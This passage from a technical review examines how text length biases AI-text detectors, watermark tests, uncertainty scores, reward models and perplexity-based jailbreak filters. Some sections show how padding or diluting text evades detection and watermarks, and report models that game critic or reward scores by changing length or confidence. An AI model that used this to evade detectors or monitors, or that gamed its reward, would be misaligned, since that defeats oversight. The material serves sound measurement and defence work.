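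Log-likelihood has no such compensation. Human text averages −3.46 at 200 tokens, with a standard deviation of 0.42, and −5.48 at 10 tokens, with a larger standard deviation of 1.37. Even so, the 5% threshold for 200 tokens, about −2.77, is 2.0 standard deviations above the average at 10 tokens, compared with 1.6 at 200. From these figures, Janga and Zhan predict a false-positive rate of about 2.5% at 10 tokens. The measured rate is 1.0%.

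For Binoculars at 10 tokens, the simple formula predicts a rate of 36%, but the measured rate is 29.4%. Replacing the formula's assumed spread with the measured one lowers the prediction to 29%. The formula is less accurate at 100 tokens, where it predicts 12.2% but the measured rate is 19.1%.

A change of genre may explain part of this gap. AG News had only 102 articles with at least 200 tokens, so news made up 2.5% of the human passages at that length but a third at shorter lengths. Any comparison with the 200-token threshold therefore mixes the effects of length and genre. The short passages were also the openings of longer documents, so a complete ten-token message may score differently.

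### A threshold for each length

Binned calibration sets a separate threshold for each range of lengths, using m human texts from that range. The detector gives a new text a p-value of

(1 + the number of those human texts that score at least as high) / (m + 1),

and flags the text if the p-value is at most α. If 3 of 99 human texts score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 4/100. A detector with a 5% limit flags it, and one with a 1% limit doesn't.

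The method guarantees a false-positive rate of at most α for human texts from the same population as the calibration texts. A new human text is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing in the top 5% is at most 5%. This reasoning, called conformal prediction, doesn't require normally distributed scores. This is useful for Binoculars, where thresholds from a fitted normal curve flagged only 1.1% to 3.2% of human texts when the target was 5%.

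The guarantee applies to the false-positive rate averaged over possible calibration samples, so the rate for any one sample can be higher or lower. When Janga and Zhan divided their documents at random 300 times, the average rate was between 4.93% and 5.02% for every detector and length, but single divisions commonly gave rates between about 3.5% and 6.7%.

The false-positive rate varies less with larger calibration samples. For log-likelihood, it ranged from 1.9% to 9.8% with 100 human texts of 50 tokens, and from 4.3% to 6.0% with 1,500. A 1% limit on false positives needs at least 99 texts per bin, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of calibration texts in the bin.

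Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Bounding False Positives*, proposed multiscaled conformal prediction, which sets a separate threshold for each length interval, 100 units wide by default. They calibrated it on 5,000 human texts and tested it on 2,500 human and 2,500 AI texts from the same collection. With a false-positive limit of 0.5%, separate thresholds raised the recall of the Binoculars detector from 70.2% to 84.3% on their own collection, RealDet, and from 28.5% to 73.3% on another, MAGE. With a limit of 5%, the gain on MAGE was only 0.1 percentage points.

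Separate thresholds for each length group help more when the false-positive limit is strict, because a single threshold has to be high enough for the groups with the most extreme human scores, and it then misses AI texts of other lengths. But a limit of 0.5% requires at least 199 human texts in each bin, so 5,000 texts can support at most 25 bins. In a test with 2,500 human texts, 0.5% is only 12 or 13 texts, so the measured false-positive rates are imprecise.

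Even with binned calibration, false-positive rates can vary with length if the bins are wide, because the guarantee applies to a text drawn at random from the whole bin, not to a text of a particular length. In Janga and Zhan's test, one threshold for all passages of 10 to 100 tokens had an average false-positive rate of almost 5% for both log-likelihood and Binoculars. But as length increased, the rate rose from 2.1% to 8.3% for log-likelihood and fell from 10.6% to 1.4% for Binoculars. Zhu and colleagues also found that performance varied with bin width, so an operator should check the rate at both ends of each bin.

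### When the detector should give no verdict

Janga and Zhan add an abstention rule for lengths at which the detector catches too few AI texts. For each length bin, the program estimates recall on a separate sample of AI texts and computes a 95% confidence interval. If the upper end of the interval is below a chosen floor, the detector reports insufficient evidence for every text in that bin. This decision depends on a text's length but not on its score, so the false-positive guarantee still holds for the remaining texts.

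With a recall floor of 80%, all three detectors abstained at every length. With a floor of 50%, only Binoculars gave verdicts, at 200 tokens. With a floor of 30%, all three gave verdicts at 200 tokens but not at shorter lengths. Comparing the upper end of the recall interval with the floor is lenient, because a bin with few AI test texts may pass just because its interval is wide. An operator who wants to be confident of useful recall should compare the lower end instead.

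The best recall in the test was 59.1%, for Binoculars at 200 tokens. If 100 of 1,000 passages of that length were AI text, the detector would flag about 59 of them. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it would also flag 45 human passages, so 43% of its flags would be wrong. At 10 tokens, it would flag 10 or 11 AI passages and still flag 45 human ones, so about four in five flags would be wrong.

Janga and Zhan estimate that log-likelihood would need about 1,100 tokens to reach 80% recall at a 5% false-positive rate. Their estimate ignores differences between documents, which don't shrink with length, so the actual number could be much higher.

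### Genre, writers and editing

Setting a separate threshold for each length doesn't correct for genre. At 50 tokens, a single log-likelihood threshold for all three collections had a false-positive rate of 4.9% overall, but 13.2% on Wikipedia passages and 0.8% on news passages. Separate thresholds for each genre would help if the operator knew the genre of every text. With three genres, six lengths and 1,000 human texts per bin, the operator would need 18,000 human texts.

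Recall also depends on the kind of text. At 200 tokens, Binoculars caught 85.4% of AI-written reviews but only 33.8% of AI passages on Wikipedia topics. Log-likelihood caught 61.1% of the passages by Llama and 11.5% of those by Mistral. A detector's average recall can therefore differ widely from its recall on a particular genre or generator.

Zhu and colleagues calibrated Binoculars on one collection of texts and tested it on others. Thresholds set on BBC news, paper abstracts or Reddit answers produced more false positives than thresholds set on collections with many genres. A varied calibration set is safer when the genre is unknown, but the false positive rate may still differ between genres.

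Detectors may also flag non-native writers of English more often than native ones. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) discusses reports of this bias but considers the evidence insufficient at the time. It suggests that non-native writers may follow standard sentence patterns more closely, which makes their text easier for a model to predict.

In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested 13 detectors on a much larger data set. It contains 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic papers and application essays, together with versions revised by professional native-speaking editors. The table gives false-positive rates for five of the detectors on documents from 2018 to 2022, nearly all of which predate ChatGPT. MAGE and RADAR are classifiers trained on human and AI text (the MAGE classifier shares its name with the test collection).

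| Detector | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |

The absolute rates reflect the choice of threshold more than the writers. Park and colleagues converted each score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold for every detector. A rate near 100% means that 0.5 was a bad threshold for that score, and calibrating the threshold on human text would have lowered the rate. The study also has no comparison group of native writers, so it can't show whether non-native writers are at a disadvantage.

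The comparison between versions is stronger evidence that style matters. Topic and author were the same, and the median length changed by only 6.5 words, so length can't explain the differences. Editing made MAGE flag fewer documents and Fast-DetectGPT flag more. The paper gives MAGE's drop as 9.1 percentage points in one table and 13.0 in another. MAGE's average score fell by 0.032 in the least edited fifth of documents and by 0.214 in the most edited fifth. However, the amount of editing explained at most 4.1% of the variation in score changes for each of the 13 detectors.

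After native speakers revised the documents, the average log-likelihood score moved slightly toward that of AI text, perhaps because editors remove mistakes to which a model assigns low probability. This doesn't fit well with the idea that non-native writing is easier to predict, since revision should then have moved the score the other way. Student essays with a limited vocabulary may give different results from research papers. Janga and Zhan advise separate calibration and testing for groups such as non-native writers, but they did not test this.

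### How length affects a watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the green-list watermark. Before choosing each token, the generating program uses the preceding token and a secret rule to divide the vocabulary into green and red tokens. It then raises the model's scores for the green tokens, which makes them more likely. Anyone who knows the rule can recreate the lists and count the green tokens without running the model. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green and a text of T tokens contains G green ones, the detector computes

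z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The z-score, z, is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds the count expected by chance. In text without the watermark, z has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at every length. A threshold of 4 should therefore give a false-positive rate of about 0.003% regardless of length, without calibration on human writing.

Length affects recall. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 60% of the tokens in a watermarked text are green. A text of 100 tokens has 60 green tokens, while chance would produce 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so z is 2. A text of 400 tokens has 240 instead of 200, with a standard deviation of 10, so z is 4. If someone adds 1,200 unmarked tokens to the 400, the combined text has about 840 green tokens instead of 800, with a standard deviation of 20, so z falls back to 2.

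Many watermarks are stronger than this. In a test by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, 200-token texts had an average of 159.5 green tokens, a z of 8.4, and the detector caught 98.4% of them with a threshold of 4. It mainly missed texts in which the next token was nearly certain, such as passages the model had memorized, because the watermark has little influence on those choices. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) reports weaker watermarks in code and legal text, so genre can reduce recall here too.

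Repetition can raise the false-positive rate because the same pair of tokens always gets the same colour. A human text that repeats a green pair therefore has extra green tokens. If one such pair supplies 80 of the 400 tokens in a text and half of the other 320 are green, the count is 240 and z is 4, even though the text has no watermark. Counting each pair only once prevents this.

The normal approximation is another source of error, especially for short texts. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that the z-score produces more false positives than expected. For example, if a quarter of the vocabulary is green, a 16-token text needs at least 11 green tokens to exceed a threshold of 4. The exact binomial probability of getting that many is 0.029%, about nine times the nominal 0.003%. An operator can avoid the approximation by calculating the binomial probability directly.

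### Searching for a marked passage

Adding unmarked text lowers a watermark's z-score only if the marked share of the text falls faster than 1/√T, where T is the document's total length. If a quarter of the text is always marked, z grows in proportion to √T. If the marked passage has a fixed length, z falls in proportion to 1/√T as the rest of the document grows. Kirchenbauer and colleagues kept the marked share fixed and found that detection improved with length.

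*WaterSeeker* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) inserted watermarked passages of 100 to 400 tokens into Wikipedia text of 10,000 tokens. Tests on the whole text missed 98.0% to 99.3% of them.

A windowed test computes z for many stretches of the document and uses the highest value. The expected z is highest when the window covers exactly the marked passage, because a shorter window leaves out marked tokens and a longer one includes unmarked tokens. In the 1,600-token example, a 400-token window over the marked passage would restore z to 4.

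Taking the maximum score over more windows raises the chance of a false alarm. The 1,600-token text contains 1,201 windows of 400 tokens, so with a threshold of 4, the upper limit on the false-positive rate is about 3.8%, compared with 0.003% for a single test. Keeping the limit at 0.003% would require a threshold of about 5.4. At a 60% green rate, a marked passage would then need about 730 tokens, instead of 400, for its expected z to reach the threshold.

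Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed WinMax, which searches windows of every length for the highest watermark score and sets its threshold using unwatermarked texts. These texts should be as long as the document being tested, because a longer document has more windows and so more opportunities for a high score by chance. Without this search, the watermark score would not need calibration by length.

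WinMax is also slow, because a 10,000-token document has about 50 million windows to check. In the test by Pan and colleagues, it took 1,632 seconds per document. Their WaterSeeker took 1.75 seconds, because it first finds areas with unusually high scores and then searches only around them. It caught 78.7% of the watermarked passages in text by Llama 2, compared with 80.7% for WinMax, and each method wrongly flagged 5 of 300 unwatermarked documents. In a simulation with random tokens, a false-positive limit of one in a million per window led to a false-positive rate of 0.54% per document.

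Dividing the text into fewer windows makes the threshold easier to set. *Fast segmentation of watermarked texts from large language models* (2025) divides a text of n tokens into √n blocks, so a 10,000-token document has 100 blocks of 100 tokens. It sets the threshold from the distribution of the highest block score in unwatermarked text, which limits the chance that any block in an unwatermarked document triggers a false alarm. However, a watermarked passage that falls across two blocks is harder to detect.

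*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses windows whose lengths double from 50 tokens upwards, each overlapping the next by half. Its watermark influences the random choice between tokens instead of using green lists, but it has the same problem with dilution. In a document of 12,000 tokens, the method searches about 960 windows and multiplies the p-value of the best one by that number. It then multiplies the result by 3 because it also tests the whole text and a combination of several windows. To reach a final p-value of 0.01, the best window needs a p-value below about 0.0000035.

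Despite this penalty, the search found 400 marked tokens in a 12,000-token document, with a final p-value below 0.0001. A test of the whole text could not reach a p-value of 0.01 in documents longer than about 4,000 tokens. When Sander and colleagues split the 400 tokens into separate fragments in an 8,000-token document, the search still worked with three fragments but failed with five of about 80 tokens each. A test of windowed detection should therefore vary the number of marked passages as well as the length of the document.

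If a detector reports which passages are marked, an error rate that counts passages can be misleading. Suppose it reports nine correct passages of 50 tokens each and one false passage of 450. Only 10% of the passages are false, but they contain half the reported tokens. Wang, Ma and Ma (2026), in *Query-efficient scan-and-search watermark localization*, limit the expected share of false tokens instead. They divide the document into blocks and compute an e-value for each, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 in unmarked text. They rank the blocks by e-value and report the largest possible group at the top of the ranking in which every block has an e-value of at least

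N / (αC),

where N is the number of tokens in the document, C is the number in the group, and α is the limit on the expected share of false tokens. In a 10,000-token document with a limit of 5%, a single 400-token block needs an e-value of 500, but a single 50-token block needs 4,000. The limit holds even if the evidence from different blocks is correlated.

A passage can test positive even if most of it isn't AI text. *FissionGuard* (2026) notes that a short marked insertion can provide strong evidence of a watermark in a long, otherwise unmarked passage. It therefore tests the proportion of marked tokens in each passage and limits the share of false reports. A teacher who suspects that AI wrote most of an essay needs this kind of test, because a few pasted sentences could trigger an ordinary watermark detector.

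## Removing length and other nuisances from a score

Setting a separate threshold for each length changes the decision but not the score. That isn't enough when the score is also used, for example, to rank answers for review or to train a model. Engineers then have to correct the score itself. They can subtract the part that length predicts, compare the score with a second model's, or change the model that produces it.

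### Subtracting what length predicts

A regression correction estimates the average score at each length and keeps only the difference from that average, the residual. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, apply this to scores that measure how uncertain a language model is about its output:

1. Collect outputs and record the length n and the uncertainty u of each. This step needs no labels.
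2. Fit a straight line, û = αn + β, by least squares.
3. Give each new output the corrected score u − û.
4. If quality changes with length, fit a second line, q̂ = δn + γ, to outputs with a known quality score, and use u − û − q̂ instead.

The fourth step subtracts the expected quality from the residual, so a lower expected quality gives a higher corrected uncertainty. This adds back the part of the trend that tracks quality. Suppose û is 1 + 0.02n and q̂ is 0.9 − 0.002n. An answer of 100 tokens with an uncertainty of 3.5 and one of 200 tokens with an uncertainty of 5.5 both have a residual of 0.5. Their expected qualities are 0.7 and 0.5, so their final scores are −0.2 and 0, and the longer answer counts as more uncertain. The result depends on the units of u and q, so the two scores need a common scale.

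Vashurin and colleagues found that length biases common scores in opposite directions. The negative log-likelihood of the whole output, which they call sequence probability, rises with length, so the model looks less confident about long outputs. Two scores that already divide by length usually fall as outputs get longer. These are perplexity, which they compute as the mean surprisal per token, and mean entropy, which is the expected surprisal at each step, averaged over the output.

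The table shows the slopes for Llama 3.1 8B, on normalized scales, and the average gains from the correction across models. The gains are in the prediction-rejection ratio, which measures how much discarding the most uncertain outputs first improves average quality. The ratio is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one.

| Task | Slope of quality | Slope of sequence probability | Gain | Slope of perplexity | Gain |
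|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (slopes for German–English) | −0.03 | 0.45 | 0.09 | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.26 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic problems | −0.28 | 0.42 | 0.00 | −0.11 | 0.09 |

On arithmetic problems, longer answers were more often wrong. The sequence probability score already rose with length, so the correction replaced one upward trend with another and did not help. Perplexity fell with length, and correcting it helped. The correction improved the performance of mean entropy by 0.08 on translation, 0.01 on summaries and 0.08 on arithmetic. A score based on how much several sampled outputs differ in wording changed little with length in translation, and the correction barely improved it there.

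For translation, the paper skips the fourth step on the grounds that quality hardly depends on length. Its table gives p-values below 0.05 for 45 of the 72 quality trends, although the paper states that most are not statistically significant. Most of these trends are small compared with the trend in sequence probability, but they are not always small compared with the trend in perplexity. On one German–English set, the slope was −0.18 for quality and −0.05 for perplexity. The true quality trend is uncertain because the quality scores came from learned metrics, which can also have a length bias.

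### What residuals remove and what they leave

A residual discards real signal when length and the label share a cause. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard. Answers to easy questions have 100 tokens, an uncertainty of 1 and an error rate of 10%. Answers to hard questions have 300 tokens, an uncertainty of 3 and an error rate of 50%. The uncertainty score detects wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.74. A line fitted to uncertainty against length predicts every score exactly, so all the residuals are zero and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

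Adding back the quality trend restores the 0.74, but the corrected score then depends only on length, so a length-only baseline would do just as well. The corrected score would also fail wherever the relation between length and errors changes. When Althoubi tested several confidence signals on new sets of questions, length became less accurate in all eight models and transferred worst of the signals.

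The correction can also remove part of the real difference between classes. If the AI texts in a sample are longer than the human ones, fitting one line to both groups counts some of the score difference due to authorship as an effect of length. *Penalizing Length* defines length bias as the gap between the expected score at a given length and the true quality, so a correction for it should compare cases of equal quality. For a detector, this means fitting the trend to negative cases alone.

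Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, fitted the length trend within classes for a critic, a network that predicts whether a mathematical solution is correct. Among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, the critic's score correlated at −0.43 with length. The correction divides solutions by length into ten equal groups and subtracts an offset from the scores in each group. The offsets are estimated separately from the score gap between correct and incorrect solutions. The correction changed the correlation with length from −0.58 to −0.26 among correct solutions and from −0.32 to 0.22 among incorrect ones. A single set of offsets could not fit both classes, and the AUROC fell slightly, from 0.959 to 0.941.

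A straight line doesn't fully remove a curved length trend. In the earlier example of a text whose first ten tokens are harder to predict, the mean surprisal is 3 + 20/n, or 5.0 at 10 tokens, 3.5 at 40 and 3.1 at 200. The best line through these points leaves residuals of about 0.58, −0.69 and 0.11, so texts of 40 tokens look unusually predictable. Surprisal can't be negative, but the line predicts −1.5 at 800 tokens. A regression on 1/n would fit this trend exactly.

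More flexible curves don't reliably work better than a straight line. For Czech–English translation with Llama, a straight line raised the prediction-rejection ratio of mean entropy from 0.44 to 0.58. A quadratic curve reached only 0.46 and a cubic one 0.59, although a quadratic curve always fits the training data at least as well as a line. For sequence probability, though, each added degree helped.

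Althoubi instead converts scores and lengths to ranks before removing the trend, which works better for curves that only rise or only fall. Applying the correction to length itself is a useful check, since the AUROC of length should then be 0.5, as it was in Althoubi's study. One probe's AUROC rose from 0.466 to 0.510 after the correction, so length had been masking some of the probe's signal, though both values are close to chance.

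Even if the average score at each length is estimated perfectly and subtracted, the spread of the residuals still depends on length. In Janga and Zhan's human texts, the standard deviation is 1.37 at 10 tokens and 0.42 at 200. If the residuals are normally distributed, a threshold of 1 gives a false-positive rate of 23% at 10 tokens and 0.9% at 200. Dividing each residual by the standard deviation for its length makes the false-positive rate at a given threshold the same for both lengths, provided that the distribution has the same shape at both. Otherwise, binned calibration is safer.

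### Dividing by a reference model

Regression can remove only nuisances that someone has named and measured, but a second model can also cancel unnamed ones, as long as they affect both models' scores equally.

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019) developed this approach for detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. A model can give such an input a high likelihood because its background is easy to predict. The method therefore trains a reference model on randomly altered copies of the training data. The alterations destroy much of the meaningful structure but keep the general statistics. The score of an input x is

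log p(x) − log p₀(x),

where p is the main model's probability and p₀ the reference model's. Subtracting the logarithms is the same as dividing the probabilities.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains how the background can cancel out of the score. Suppose the input consists of a background and a foreground, and each model's probability for the input is the product of its probabilities for the two. If both models give the background the same probability, the score depends only on how much better the main model predicts the foreground than the other model does. The original paper reports large improvements on images and genetic sequences.

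*Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (2019) applied the method to requests that a dialogue system can't handle. To train the reference model, it replaced random words with others, choosing common words more often as replacements. If a polite opening lowers the log-likelihood by 12 under both models, the opening doesn't affect the score, however long it is.

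The ratio does not always remove the effect of length. The main model should predict familiar text better than the reference does, so each token adds a positive amount to the ratio on average. Suppose familiar requests average −3.0 per token under the main model and −3.4 under the reference. The ratio is then 4 for a request of 10 tokens and 40 for one of 100. Dividing by the number of tokens gives 0.4 at both lengths, but this mean still varies less among longer requests.

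A poor reference can also add noise. If the token scores of both models have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.45. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation is 1.18, so the ratio is noisier than the original score. A reference that predicts the foreground as well as the main model does cancels the signal too. The designer should check on negative cases that the ratio varies less with each known nuisance than the original score did, and should add positive cases to check that the ratio still separates them from the negative ones.

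### Corrections for judges and reward models

Some scores come from a model trained or prompted to assess quality, so there may be no token probabilities to adjust. A reward model learns from pairs of responses to predict which one people prefer, and developers use its scores to train language models. Like an automatic judge, it can score a response higher just because it is longer.

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, has a judge compare a model's responses with those of a baseline system. Developers could raise a model's win rate by making its responses longer, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for this. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), the correction fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length from the baseline's response. The corrected win rate is the prediction for responses of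 equal length. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on human votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

The prediction is reliable only if a model sometimes writes responses about as long as the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check this. Suppose a model's responses are always 500 tokens longer than the baseline's and win 73% of the time. The judge may prefer their content, or the content may be no better and the judge may favor length, with each extra token adding 0.002 to the log-odds of winning. Both explanations fit the data, but the corrected win rate is 73% under the first and 50% under the second.

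Later work found that a correction can reduce the correlation between reward and length across a whole test set but not among responses to the same prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested a method that subtracts a smooth curve of reward against length. On AlpacaEval prompts, it reduced the average absolute correlation from 0.316 to 0.037 across five reward models. Within prompts, the four newer models all ended with negative correlations, three of them stronger than before. On arithmetic problems, all five models ended with positive correlations.

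For example, suppose a factual question has two answers of 50 and 100 tokens, both with a reward of 1, and a request for an essay has two of 500 and 550 tokens, both with a reward of 3. Length doesn't affect reward within either prompt, but a line fitted to all four points rises by 0.0044 per token. Subtracting that line lowers the longer answer's score by about 0.22 relative to the shorter answer for each prompt. A system that picks the best of several answers would then always choose the shorter one.

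Another option is to change how the reward model is trained. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method called DIR, in which a small classifier uses the reward model's internal activations to predict which of two responses is longer. To make the activations less informative about relative length, training reduces an upper bound on the mutual information between the two. Unlike a linear correction, DIR can also target nonlinear relations.

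DIR lowered the correlation between reward and length only from 0.533 to 0.468, though this was the lowest of the methods tested. Some of the remaining correlation may be legitimate. The training data do not explain it, since preferred examples averaged 623 tokens and rejected ones 707, including the prompts. The correlation is also calculated over responses to different prompts, while DIR hides which response in a pair is longer. The results were more encouraging after training a language model, whose average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2% with DIR and fell to 61.4% with a fixed penalty of 0.001 per token.

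Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, correct a trained reward model by editing its activations. They average the activations for long correct answers to arithmetic problems, subtract the average for short correct answers, and treat the difference as the direction that represents length. They then remove the part of each activation that lies along that direction.

One test measured how often each model scored a correct answer above a wrong one, using a short and a long version of the correct answer. An older model, DeBERTa, did so 49.5% of the time when the correct answer was short and 83.7% when it was long. After the correction, the figures were 45.8% and 46.6%, so its apparent accuracy on long answers had come from length. A newer model from the Allen Institute for AI had the opposite bias, with 81.2% for short answers and 56.2% for long ones. The correction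 changed these to 81.9% and 75.5%.

On new data from the RewardBench2 benchmark, the correction reduced DeBERTa's rank correlation with length from 0.611 to 0.067 but raised the Allen Institute model's from 0.369 to 0.441. Fein and colleagues think the correlation rose because the correction removed an unfair penalty on long answers. That explanation fits the arithmetic test, but the correlation can't confirm it because it doesn't hold quality constant. The model's accuracy on the benchmark fell from 79.8% to 77.9%, within the 5-point loss that Fein and colleagues had set as acceptable.

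The correction did better than the smooth curve among 64 responses to the same prompt, cutting the average absolute correlation with length from 0.10 to 0.04 on AlpacaEval. For this test, Fein and colleagues fitted a new direction to AlpacaEval prompts because the choice of examples matters. In the later evaluation by Lamparth and colleagues, which shares several authors with the Fein paper, the method still made results worse for one of five reward models.

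This method does not work well for some nuisances. Removing a direction for agreement with the user could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other losses. Fein and colleagues also found that rewards vary with how closely a response matches the style of particular language models. They measured this match with a reference comparison, taking the response's predictability under one model and subtracting its median predictability under the others. The correlations between this measure and reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models.

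Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, edit individual neurons in a reward model. On 500 examples, they find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks or bold text. When the model scores a new response, they set these neurons, under 2% of the total, to their median values. They aim to estimate what the reward would be if all responses were alike in these respects.

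The table compares this with two simpler corrections on FsfairX, a reward model that clearly favors longer answers. The first two columns give accuracy on RewardBench. The last two give accuracy on RM-Bench, one for pairs where the better answer has the more elaborate style and one for pairs where it has the plainer style.

| Correction | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | Better answer elaborate | Better answer plain |
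|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| 0.001 per character | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| Smooth curve of length | 93.5% | 86.0% | 59.6% | 80.1% |
| Neurons set to medians | 95.3% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasize that their neuron method avoids the losses that the other methods have when the better answer is long or elaborate. For this model, it does so mainly by changing very little, and most of the bias remains. The smooth curve overcorrects for style, but its overall accuracy on RewardBench was 90.1%, compared with 86.8% for the neuron method. Language models trained on preferences from the edited reward model did improve slightly; for Llama 3 8B, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 49.7% to 51.2%.

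A reward model can also learn to favor responses that address the prompt, which requires no measurement of length. In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a decoder to reconstruct a representation of the prompt from the response. A small reconstruction error suggests that the response addresses the prompt. The error was smaller for an original response than for a version rewritten with more stylistic padding in up to 87.7% of pairs, but it was near chance at telling preferred from rejected responses, so the decoder can supplement a reward model but not replace one. Using it in training raised accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. Safe refusals can have a large error because they don't closely follow the prompt's topic, so the method switches off the extra signal when the preferred response has a much larger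 error than the rejected one.

### When the writer controls the length

A length correction lets a writer lower the score by adding predictable text. Suppose a detector flags texts with high total surprisal, after subtracting 0.3 per token. Fifty extra tokens with a surprisal of 0.05 each add 2.5 to the total, but the correction subtracts 15, so the corrected score falls by 12.5. In general, adding m tokens with an average surprisal of c changes the corrected score by m(c − 0.3). Without the correction, extra tokens could only raise the score. Using a separate threshold for each length has the same weakness, because the threshold for total surprisal rises with length.

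*Unlocking the Critic* trained a language model to solve mathematical problems, using a critic's score as the reward. Its four training runs applied different amounts of length correction to that score. The table gives the strength of the correction as how much it varies among responses to the same problem, divided by the average score gap between right and wrong responses. Accuracy is measured on problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, and was 21.2% before training.

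| Strength of the correction | Change in response length | Highest accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The model learned to write shorter responses with no correction and longer ones with a strong correction. Accuracy eventually fell in every run. Adding a threshold stopped the drift. The reward became 1 if the corrected score exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, so raising the score further did not increase the reward. Response length then stayed within 13% of its starting value for 310 steps. The correction was still necessary, since responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps with the threshold alone.

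Even there, the threshold had limits. By step 300, the share of responses that earned the reward exceeded the share that were correct by about 5 percentage points, up from less than 1 point or so at the start. A threshold doesn't give a detector comparable protection, because a detector already makes a yes-or-no decision, and someone who wants to evade it only has to cross the threshold once.

Penalizing one nuisance can also lead a model to substitute another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with increasing penalties on length. Its average response fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but it also expressed more confidence. Its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%, while its multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same. They prove that no measurement on a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from such a substitution, even if the true quality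 of every response is known. An evaluator therefore has to measure the properties of texts written to suit the corrected score, including properties that the correction did not target.

The next table compares designs on one example. A text of 100 tokens has a total surprisal of 60 under the main model and 30 under the reference model. Someone then appends 50 tokens, each with a surprisal of 0.05 under both models.

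| Score | Before | After | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 60 | 62.5 | Long harmless texts score high |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.42 | Dilution |
| Sum minus 0.3 per token | 30 | 17.5 | Falls without limit |
| Same, with the deduction capped at 35 | 30 | 27.5 | Drift with length returns above 117 tokens |
| Sum minus the reference model's surprisal | 30 | 30 | Falls if the reference finds the added tokens harder |
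| Highest mean of any 100-token window | 0.60 | 0.60 | More windows cause more false alarms |

A cap limits the benefit of padding, but it suits only systems that split long texts before scoring them. The reference model handles padding better than a flat deduction per token because it subtracts only what each token is expected to add to the score, so predictable padding gives no advantage. Scores for fixed windows need no length correction, and padding after a passage leaves that passage's own window unchanged. As with watermarks, more windows require a higher threshold, but the threshold rises slowly, whereas the total flat deduction grows in proportion to the padding.

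## Combining token scores in a safety monitor

Harmful content may fill a whole prompt or take up one sentence among a million tokens of code. A safety monitor has to detect it in both cases without flagging too many harmless texts, and its aggregation rule largely determines whether it can. Some early monitors averaged a language model's surprisal over the prompt. Newer monitors often use probes, whose designers have tried many ways to combine the token scores.

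### Perplexity filters

In 2023, researchers used automated search to find strings of tokens that make a language model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The strings usually look like gibberish, so they have high surprisal under a language model. A perplexity filter rejects prompts whose surprisal is too high.

*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tests two surprisal filters. One flags a prompt if its mean surprisal exceeds a threshold. The other divides the prompt into windows of 10 tokens and flags it if the mean of any window exceeds a second threshold. Each threshold was the highest value among a set of harmful requests with no added strings. Both filters caught almost every prompt with an added 20-token string. But averaged over five models, the first filter also flagged 6.3% of ordinary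 instructions from AlpacaEval, and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%. With one model, the windowed filter flagged 16.2%. The thresholds were too low for these instructions, which are more varied than the requests used to set them.

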